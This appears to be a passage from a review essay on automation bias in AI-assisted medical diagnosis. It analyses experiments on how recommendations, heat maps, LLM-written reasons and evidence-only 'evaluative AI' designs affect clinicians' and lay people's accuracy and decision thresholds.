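Mammography suits such experiments because radiologists already sort mammograms into a few standard categories, called BI-RADS, by how suspicious each one looks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category but no reason for it. The researchers had chosen the suggestions but presented them as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

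Inexperienced radiologists reading mammograms picked the right category almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong, according to the trade magazine Inside Precision Medicine. Among radiologists who averaged more than 15 years' experience, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%, so experience protected them only partly. Because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, these gaps combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

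A 2026 eye-tracking study led by Adnan Taib at the University of Nottingham compared mammogram readings made with AI to unaided readings. The test set contained 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI had missed a cancer and 14 on which it had raised a false alarm, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract from the same research group, describes ten readers from the British screening service with a median of 14 years' experience. When the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI, as AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* reports. With 14 such cases, that is a fall from about ten cancers detected to between five and six.

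False alarms seem to do less damage than missed cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers, who suggest that readers may simply dismiss false alarms. A radiologist can inspect the spot marked by a false alarm but has nothing to check when the tool misses a cancer. An explanation may not help much with a missed cancer either, since there is little to explain when the tool has found nothing.

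### Heat maps beside good and bad advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, isolated the effect of the explanation. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 US states and showed them written cases with chest X-rays. Every patient had acute respiratory failure, and the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease had caused it. Half of the clinicians were shown only an AI model's estimates, and the other half also saw a heat map of each X-ray as an explanation.

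Unaided, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account from the researchers' own university, the University of Michigan, reports that advice from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also trained models to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Advice from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. An attentive reader could have spotted the bias from the heat maps, which marked low bone density, a sign of age, rather than anything in the lungs. Yet they did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

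This experiment comes close to testing the claim by Baum and colleagues that a person who disagrees with a tool needs to know the tool's reasons. Clinicians could see the biased models' bad reasons on the screen but did not decide any better. Jabbour argues that clinicians have to understand what the explanation is communicating. Highlighted bones, for example, mean little to a doctor who does not know that a model can estimate age from an X-ray.

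The figures also give a rough idea of how much biased advice a hospital could tolerate. If a share *q* of the unexplained advice comes from a biased model, the net change in accuracy is

2.9 × (1 − *q*) − 11.3 × *q*

which falls below zero once *q* exceeds about 20%.

One possible reason for the failure is that clinicians don't consult explanations when they most need them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive care physicians in a simulation suite with a mannequin as the patient. A nurse asked each physician for the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The physician prescribed the doses, then saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation with four explanations on the same screen, and could change the doses.

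Physicians fixed their eyes on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, but almost all the extra looks went to the recommendation. They looked at each explanation about 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a group. They still rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations.

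Nagendran and colleagues also measured how far the advice moved each dose:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

A physician who plans to give 200 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 400 and settles on 250 has moved a quarter of the way to the recommendation and scores 0.25. This score was not strongly linked to the number of looks. Every physician saw all four explanations, so the experiment can't show what they would have prescribed without explanations.

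Heat maps did better in a 2026 experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, which AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first unaided, then with AI advice, and finally with both advice and heat maps. Without telling them, the researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the advice before reading the mammogram, they followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heat maps and in 32 (17.8%) with them. When they read the mammogram first, they switched to the wrong category in 33.9% of cases without heat maps and 17.2% with them.

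The error rate halved when the radiologists used the heat maps, but practice may explain part of the drop. They used the heat maps only in the last round, when they had already read the mammograms twice and used the tool once. The tool's errors were also artificial. If the heat maps still came from the unaltered model, some of them may have contradicted the category printed beside them. A real error would tend to come with a heat map that fits the wrong answer, making it harder to catch.

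*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that looks for the features doctors use to recognise melanoma and diagnoses it when at least two are present. The system lists these features in words and outlines them on the image. Its stated reasons are therefore part of how it reaches the diagnosis, unlike a heat map added afterwards. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images unaided, then with the system's diagnoses, and finally with the explanations as well. The explanations raised their confidence and their trust in the system, which would be a drawback if it happened equally when the system was wrong.

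The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found that 76 dermatologists made more accurate diagnoses with explained predictions than with predictions alone, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.013). The gain was unrelated to their experience. This result is the clearest evidence that an explanation can help specialists, although overall accuracy does not show whether they caught more of the system's errors.

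### Reasons written by language models

A language model can explain its recommendations in ordinary prose, which takes no special training to read. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unmodified, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

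Physicians who received unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The course evidently did not fully protect physicians from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

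Both groups had access to the same kind of recommendation, so the trial measures the effect of errors in the advice but not the effect of explanations. It also had no unaided group, so it cannot show whether physicians with flawed advice did better or worse than they would have alone. Sánchez (2026), in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* on AI in clinical reasoning, counts the trial among the smaller or design-limited studies that make up most of the evidence of harm.

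*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, did isolate the effect of the explanation. In it, 623 lay people each judged whether the moles in 12 images were melanomas or harmless. Everyone saw an AI tool's prediction, which was right for ten of the images, and its confidence. Some people saw nothing else, while others also saw a heat map, similar past cases or reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. A separate image model had made the predictions that GPT-4V explained.

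| Shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the tool was right (points) | Change when it was wrong (points) | Overall change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every type of explanation that increased the benefit of right advice also increased the harm of wrong advice. The overall gain is positive because the tool was right on five images out of six. For written reasons,

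(5/6) × 13.4 − (1/6) × 21.1 ≈ 7.7

Compared with a bare prediction, written reasons raised lay people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the tool was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. At those rates, reasons improve overall accuracy if the tool is right more than about 58% of the time, even though they make people worse at catching its errors. So for lay people, the explanations worked mainly by making the tool more persuasive.

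The written reasons were rarely entirely made up. In one case the tool misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". The mole did look irregular, but lay people lack the knowledge to recognise that an irregular mole may still be harmless.

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph with no options to choose from. Without the tool, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and the tool raised this by 21.5 percentage points overall. The gain was 25.8 points when the tool gave only a prediction and 17.7 when it added written reasons, but this difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's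 interpretation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the tool against their training.

Accuracy is a poor test of that interpretation here. Doctors who are wrong almost nine times in ten can't become much less accurate, and replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the tool's wrong diagnosis leaves their accuracy unchanged. Xu and colleagues also counted participants as "deferential" if they never gave a right answer when the tool was wrong. But a physician who ignored the tool and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would get two such images wrong 0.885² ≈ 78% of the time, and so would usually count as deferential. Better evidence is that 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the tool more than the physicians did. Expertise probably does protect people, though how much remains unclear.

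Written reasons gave the physicians a better sense of when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when to doubt a diagnosis can ask for a second opinion, although the physicians in this experiment could not.

Radiologists appear to have gained more. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning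 were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Neither of the other formats produced a clear gain over the control group.

| GPT-4 output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list, first diagnosis | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
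| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the table reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this only weakly, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with the brief diagnosis. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate, so radiologists had more right advice to follow. If they follow about 90% of right advice, five more right diagnoses per 100 cases could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. Radiologists still did better with the reasoning after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness. But on the cases where GPT-4's advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, they scored 94% with the reasoning and 90% with the brief diagnosis, a difference that was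 not significant.

When the advice was wrong, radiologists did worst with the ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five options looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others. This is a reason for caution about Miller's idea of replacing recommendations with evidence about several options, although GPT-4's list still ranked one option first.

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) discourage asking language models for any reasons to show to users. They argue that step-by-step text looks like human deliberation and can lead people to defer to the model, even though the text may not describe how the model arrived at its answer. The behavior of the lay people in the mole experiment largely fits this argument, but step-by-step reasoning made the radiologists no more likely to follow wrong advice than a brief diagnosis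 did.

Expertise may explain the difference, since explanations probably help most when they point to something the reader already knows how to check. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border, and a radiologist can compare each step of an explanation's reasoning with the scan. Lay people could understand GPT-4V's sentences but had no way to judge them. The clinicians in the X-ray experiment could see that the model had used the bones, but they needed knowledge of models rather than of lungs to catch the error.

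### Physicians with AI and AI alone

The algebra in the case against human discretion showed how selective people must be to improve on an accurate tool, and physicians have mostly not been selective enough. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which physicians had GPT-4 scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

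The physicians could ask GPT-4 anything or ignore its answers, so this trial tested access to a chatbot and did not separate the effects of advice and explanation. Some of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the physicians who used it may come from prompting, because the researchers had refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, while the physicians had to write their own.

That explanation doesn't apply to the dermatology experiment, where the prediction was already on the screen. The tool was right on about 79% of the images, but the physicians who saw its predictions put the right disease first only about 33% of the time. Even if all their right answers came from images the tool got right, they must have passed over its right diagnosis as their first choice more often than they adopted it. They may also have resisted its wrong advice.

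The radiologists were much more willing to follow GPT-4, yet GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group of them. The table of their responses suggests that when they rejected its wrong advice, they often failed to find the right diagnosis. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right in 80 of every 100 cases, and radiologists rejected about 9% of that right advice, losing about seven correct answers. They overrode its wrong advice in 14 of the other 20 cases, or 70%. With only two possible answers, all 14 overrides would have been correct, putting the radiologists ahead. But there were many possible diagnoses, so a radiologist could easily replace one wrong diagnosis with another. To match GPT-4, they had to find the right diagnosis in about half of those 14 cases.

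Physicians improve when they lack knowledge that the tool can supply. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of an actor describing chest discomfort. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. The physicians could revise their initial answers after seeing GPT-4's answers or questioning it themselves. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. Only 12% of the physicians initially chose to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, which the researchers scored as correct. The physicians received advice and reasons together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also covered only one case, for which later versions of ChatGPT sometimes recommended a different course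 of action.

Newer models show a similar benefit in treatment planning. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 invented patients. The share of plans that followed clinical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0% after the physicians reviewed AI recommendations, mainly because they left out fewer steps. Google's Gemini models generated the scenarios from a medical reference work, and one of these models graded the plans. The researchers calibrated the grader against physicians' ratings, but independent human grading would make the result more convincing.

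AI alone does not outperform physicians on every measure. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a study in ordinary clinics in which physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI. They also cite evidence that language models tend to order more tests and referrals than treating physicians do, at considerable cost. Scoring that rewards completeness will not reveal these drawbacks. The argument that discretion does harm is therefore strongest for tasks with one right answer and all the relevant information provided, such as naming the disease in a written case. It is weaker for deciding what to do about a particular patient.

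Most of the language models in these trials were versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and 2024. Clinicians would have to be even more selective to match a more accurate later model.

### What planted errors, vignettes and small samples can show

Planting errors lets researchers compare the same decision under right and wrong advice, which a hospital could not ethically do with real patients. Researchers can establish that clinicians follow some wrong advice and roughly how often they follow errors of that kind, but not how many patients would be harmed, because the researchers choose the error rate. They made 30% of the later suggestions wrong in the first mammography experiment, altered 30% in Milan and planted errors in half of the cases in Pakistan. A tool that was wrong this often would probably not stay in use for long.

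The high error rates could distort the results in either direction. Clinicians who notice several mistakes in an hour may become suspicious, while those who have come to trust the tool can miss rare errors. Real errors are also concentrated in particular kinds of patients. In the dermatology experiments, the tool tended to fail on atypical cases, where people sometimes did much better. Errors that researchers insert may not follow this pattern.

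In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with standard reading by two radiologists or with AI-supported reading. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and identified healthy women equally well. Their reading workload was 44% lower. Radiologists may well follow an AI system's mistaken advice, as the experiments suggest, and still find more cancers with it if its mistakes are rare enough. The trial did not test the effect of explanations.

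Written cases, or vignettes, have a known answer and let many clinicians judge the same patient, but people behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists reread old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In the original screening, radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the experiment, they caught 81% and cleared only 67% without AI. With AI advice, they caught 75% and cleared 86%, so the advice changed their readings less than the change in setting did.

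A vignette also leaves out the physical examination, colleagues' opinions and anything that happens later. An hour-long experiment cannot detect a gradual loss of skill. Better answers to vignettes may not lead to better health. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a trial in primary care clinics in which AI support improved treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days.

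Small samples are especially a problem when comparing types of clinician. The Milan researchers reported that heat maps cut the rate at which junior radiologists followed wrong advice from 41.7% to 20.0%, but only two of the six radiologists were junior. One unusually careful reader could have produced much of that change. Having each of them read hundreds of mammograms makes the estimate more precise for those two people, but we still learn little about other junior radiologists.

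A small trial that finds no significant effect may also have missed one. In the 2024 trial of access to GPT-4, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. Even the dermatology project had only about 19 physicians for each combination of explanation type and order of presentation. Its physicians were an estimated 8.1 points less accurate with written reasons than with a bare prediction, but the interval ran from 20.7 points lower to 4.4 points higher, so the reasons could have seriously harmed their accuracy or slightly improved it.

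## Tools that give evidence instead of an answer

Almost every tool in these experiments gave an answer and an explanation supporting it. Miller's evaluative AI instead supplies evidence and leaves the answer to the clinician. Researchers have compared the two designs with lay participants, using tasks about house prices, incomes and word puzzles. Two small experiments with doctors tested a closely related design on spine X-rays.

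### Seven diagnoses for one skin lesion

Miller illustrates the design with a consultation about a skin lesion that could fall into any of seven categories, including melanoma and a harmless mole.

1. The tool sets aside the diagnoses to which its model gives a low probability. Three remain in the example: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (BCC, a common skin cancer that seldom spreads) and actinic keratosis, a rough patch of sun-damaged skin.
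2. The doctor picks one of them to examine, say BCC.
3. The tool lists the evidence on both sides. The position on the back, the colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding favour BCC. The asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour count against it.
4. The doctor can examine the other candidates in the same way, adds whatever else they know about the patient, and decides.

The order comes from research by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues on how experts make decisions. Experts first use intuition to make a short list, then consider each option in turn, and good experts look for evidence against an option as well as for it. A tool that starts with a recommendation replaces that short list with one option.

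In its first step, evaluative AI still has some influence over which diagnoses reach the short list. Miller suggests keeping every diagnosis whose probability is close enough to the highest, perhaps without displaying the probabilities, since people may fixate on the highest one. Suppose a model gives four diagnoses probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. A margin of 40 percentage points keeps three of them, a margin of 25 keeps two, and a margin of 10 keeps only the first, which amounts to a recommendation. All three margins exclude the diagnosis at 5%, even if it is the right one.

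The design also doesn't help with values, as Miller acknowledges. It can show a doctor how well a diagnosis of BCC fits the lesion, but not whether this patient would rather have surgery or wait.

### How much a finding counts

To turn findings into evidence, a tool needs a way to measure how strongly each one bears on a diagnosis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a measure called weight of evidence, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. For a hypothesis *h* and a finding *e*,

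weight of evidence = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is its probability if the hypothesis is false. The fraction itself is the likelihood ratio. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means that the finding is equally likely either way. By Bayes' rule, the weights of independent findings add up:

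log(odds afterwards) = log(odds beforehand) + weight 1 + weight 2 + …

In an invented example, one in five lesions with a certain appearance is a basal cell carcinoma (BCC), so the odds of BCC are 1 to 4. Bleeding is four times as likely with BCC as without it, and itching is half as likely. Taking base-2 logarithms of these ratios gives whole-number weights of +2 for bleeding and −1 for itching.

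| | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Odds of BCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any finding | | | 1 to 4 |
| Bleeding | 4 | +2 | 1 to 1 |
| Itching | 0.5 | −1 | 1 to 2 |

Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of one third, up from one fifth. An evaluative tool would display the +2 and the −1 but not a diagnosis.

The sum is right only if the findings are independent once the diagnosis is known. Suppose bleeding lesions nearly always have a crust, and this one does too. A tool that adds another +2 for the crust raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%, although the crust adds almost no new information. The phrase "not *h*" can also mislead, because it groups all the rival diagnoses together. Bleeding might favour BCC over the other six as a group and still favour melanoma over BCC. Miller therefore suggests that tools should also give evidence for one hypothesis over a particular rival.

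A doctor can correct some of this by hand. Le and colleagues write the total as a sum of the weights, each multiplied by the importance the person gives it. If dense hair on the skin has produced a large but irrelevant weight, the doctor can multiply it by zero.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a working version for skin lesions, a web application in which the user uploads a magnified photograph and selects one of seven diagnoses. The application marks features on the image. For each feature, it shows five other images with the same feature and gives a weight for or against the selected diagnosis. In one version, the features have medical names, such as regular pigmentation. In the other, the software finds the features itself and numbers them, so the doctor has to work out from the examples what "Feature 3" is. On 140 test images, the models behind the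 application classified lesions about as well as the neural networks they came from, which suggests that the evidence reflects something real. The test did not involve doctors' decisions, so it does not show whether doctors decide better with the application.

When all the hypotheses start out equally likely, the one with the largest total weight of evidence is the model's own prediction. A user who adds up the evidence for each option can therefore recover the answer that the tool withheld. The advantage over an ordinary recommendation is that the user can see how close the runner-up came.

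### House prices and incomes

Le and colleagues tested the approach on 302 lay people, who each estimated whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location, and divided 100 points among the three price ranges by how likely they thought each was. The researchers picked houses so that their model's prediction was right for six and wrong for six. One group saw the prediction and the weights behind it. A second group saw the same weights but not which price range they referred to, which is a form of cognitive forcing, a technique that makes people think before they see an answer. The third group saw the weights for all three price ranges and no prediction.

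| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for all three ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right predictions | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

In earlier experiments, explanations tended to raise acceptance of both right and wrong advice. Here, the third group, who saw all the evidence, were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Their agreement with right predictions was 22 points higher than with wrong ones, compared with 8 points in the first group, and they were no slower.

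The Brier score also takes confidence into account. It is the average squared difference between a person's confidence in each answer and the result, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 80% confidence has a squared difference of 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong. Someone who is 50% sure of every answer scores 0.25, however many they get right. The third group scored significantly better than the others, but no group did well in absolute terms, which is unsurprising when half the predictions were wrong.

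That error rate also favours the evidence group, because a tool that is wrong half the time punishes people who trust it. The third group agreed with 6.6 points fewer of the right predictions and 20.6 points fewer of the wrong ones. If *a* is the tool's accuracy, the losses and gains balance when

6.6 × *a* = 20.6 × (1 − *a*)

or when the tool is right about 76% of the time. Even this assumes that everybody who rejected a wrong prediction chose the right price range instead. If some chose another wrong range, the balance falls at a lower accuracy. At these rates, then, a recommendation from a tool that is right 80% of the time would produce more correct answers than the evidence would. People might well respond differently to a more accurate tool, but the calculation shows why a result from such an error-prone one can't simply carry over to a hospital.

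Another 95 people did the same task and wrote down their reasons. On ten of the 12 houses, those who saw evidence for every price range used it more often than the other groups. Several noticed when two ranges had nearly equal evidence, and one chose the medium range because its evidence "has less variance". For another house, every weight for medium was positive and there was strong evidence against the high range. Everyone in that group chose medium, but the right answer was high. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence, and it does the same harm as a wrong recommendation.

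In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) looked for the same benefit in a different task and did not find it. 375 people in Germany each read 20 facts about four individuals, including age, education and working hours, and estimated how likely each was to earn more than the median income. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus, up to £6. The evaluative group had two buttons, one for evidence that the income was above the median and one for evidence that it was not.

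| Group | Brier score | Seconds per individual |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative group had the worst average score, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. Scores based on only four estimates per person are noisy. The three groups given evidence were clearly slower than the other two.

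Several features of the task may explain why the benefit disappeared. There were only two possible answers, so any evidence for one was equally strong evidence against the other, and participants had no third option to discover. They also had to combine up to 20 factors in their heads instead of six. The model was right for 15 (75%) of the 20 individuals from whom the researcher drew the cases, which is almost exactly the accuracy at which the house-price figures suggest that withholding a recommendation stops helping. Kornowicz's result is therefore less of a contradiction than it first appears, but it does count against any general claim that people decide better when they get evidence instead of advice.

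Participants' accounts of how they decided give another reason for doubt. Of the people who worked without a tool, 92% mentioned at least one of the individual's characteristics, compared with 55% of the evaluative group. Kornowicz suspects that participants relied on the software for part of their thinking, even when it recommended nothing. But some may have written about the tool just because it was new to them.

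### Equal accuracy with a lower threshold

Neither experiment shows whether a recommendation changes how much evidence people demand before they say yes. Signal detection theory, a method from research on perception, separates that from the ability to tell cases apart. It needs two numbers. The hit rate *H* is the share of real signals that a person reports, for instance cancers on a mammogram. The false alarm rate *F* is the share of cases without a signal in which the person reports one anyway. Then

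sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.84 and 20% into −0.84. A higher d′ means that the person distinguishes better between the two kinds of case. A higher c means that they want more evidence before they report a signal, and a negative c means that they lean towards reporting one.

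Two invented radiologists each read 200 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Correct readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 160 |
| Second radiologist | 90% | 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 | 156 |

The two radiologists are equally good at telling women with cancer from women without it, and their accuracy is nearly the same. But the first misses 20 cancers, while the second misses 10 and raises 14 more false alarms. If a tool led the first radiologist to make the same decisions as the second, a study that reported only accuracy would find almost no effect.

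Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind in an experiment with 290 people in Britain. In each puzzle, participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some of them deliberately misleading. They did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. GPT-4 generated the AI's output, and the researchers fixed its accuracy at 70%. One group had no AI. Three others received a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation and a measure of uncertainty, or with a way to explore other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

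The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or sensitivity, but they did differ in threshold. Compared with people who had no AI, the threshold was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation, 0.21 lower when people could also explore alternatives, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. With AI that gave no recommendation, it was only 0.09 lower, which could be due to chance. People who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their threshold further from the first ten puzzles to the last ten.

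This is the best support so far for Miller's claim that the recommendation itself takes control. People who could explore alternatives still demanded less evidence if they had also seen a recommendation, and the shift was largest when an explanation was added. The contrast with the evidence-only group is less certain, because its estimate of −0.09 is not far from the −0.19 for a bare recommendation, and each has a standard error of 0.06.

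Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. Whether it does harm depends on where people's thresholds start and how serious each kind of error is. People without AI were already very reluctant to report a theme, with an estimated threshold of 1.16, so those who saw recommendations were less cautious but still cautious. A forensic analyst who lowers the threshold will accuse more innocent people, but a radiologist who misses cancers because the threshold is too high might do better with a lower one. In either case, someone should choose the threshold deliberately, whereas in this experiment the screen design changed it.

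Knowledge of this kind of puzzle improved participants' sensitivity but did not change their threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. All the participants were lay people doing word puzzles, so we don't yet know whether that holds for a radiologist with 20 years of practice.

The same formulas allow a comparison with the house-price experiment. If a right prediction counts as the signal and agreeing with it counts as reporting that signal, Le and colleagues' group averages give a d′ of roughly 0.28 for people who saw the prediction and 0.61 for those who saw evidence for all three ranges. The evidence seems to have made people more discerning in that experiment, but it did not in the word puzzles, although sensitivity there improved most over time in the group that explored evidence without a recommendation.

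### Rival diagnoses for doctors

Federico Cabitza and colleagues in Milan have tried related designs on doctors. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) tested what they call pro-hoc explanations. The name comes from the Latin for "instead of that", because the explanation replaces advice. Sixteen orthopaedists each examined 18 spine X-rays and recorded whether they saw a fracture. The system then retrieved three similar X-rays with confirmed diagnoses from its files. Some matched the doctor's answer, and at least one had the opposite diagnosis, so the doctor could compare the case with one where the same answer would have been wrong. The doctors then gave a final answer.

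The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 answers, 11 for the better and five for the worse, which raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. The increase was not significant, since 16 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 5 about one time in five. The following counts correspond to the percentages that Cabitza and colleagues report for specialists and trainees.

| | Ten specialists | Six trainees |
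|---|---|---|
| Answers | 180 | 108 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 10 | 1 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy before and after | 76% to 81% | 83% to 81% |

The whole gain in accuracy came from the specialists. No trainee improved, yet the trainees rated the similar cases as more useful than the specialists did. The trainees were also more accurate at the start, perhaps because they took more care, as the researchers suggest, and they spent about 15% longer on the task. This left them less room to improve, but it doesn't explain why three of their four changes were mistakes.

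The group's next design, Judicial AI, is for medicine rather than courts. It is modelled on a trial, in which two sides argue and a judge decides. In *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), 16 spine surgeons and radiologists diagnosed 18 difficult X-rays, first alone and then with two heat maps, one for each of two opposing diagnoses. Experienced doctors became significantly more accurate on complex cases (P = 0.045), and the researchers report an overall accuracy increase of 0.24. Confidence rose too, especially on complex diagnoses. Less experienced doctors benefited less, possibly because comparing two explanations was too demanding.

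In both experiments, each doctor looked at the same X-ray twice, and the second look may have helped by itself. A comparison group that looked again without any maps would have shown whether it did. A P value of 0.045 is also weak evidence when only 16 doctors are divided by experience and the cases are divided by difficulty. Still, the two studies agree on who benefits, and they fit the earlier finding that an explanation helps most when the reader knows how to check it. They give little reason to expect that rival explanations will protect beginners.

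Under Miller's proposal, the clinician chooses the hypothesis, whereas Judicial AI selects two diagnoses and generates an argument for each. If the two diagnoses are mutually exclusive, at least one argument always supports a wrong answer, and both do if the patient has a third condition instead.

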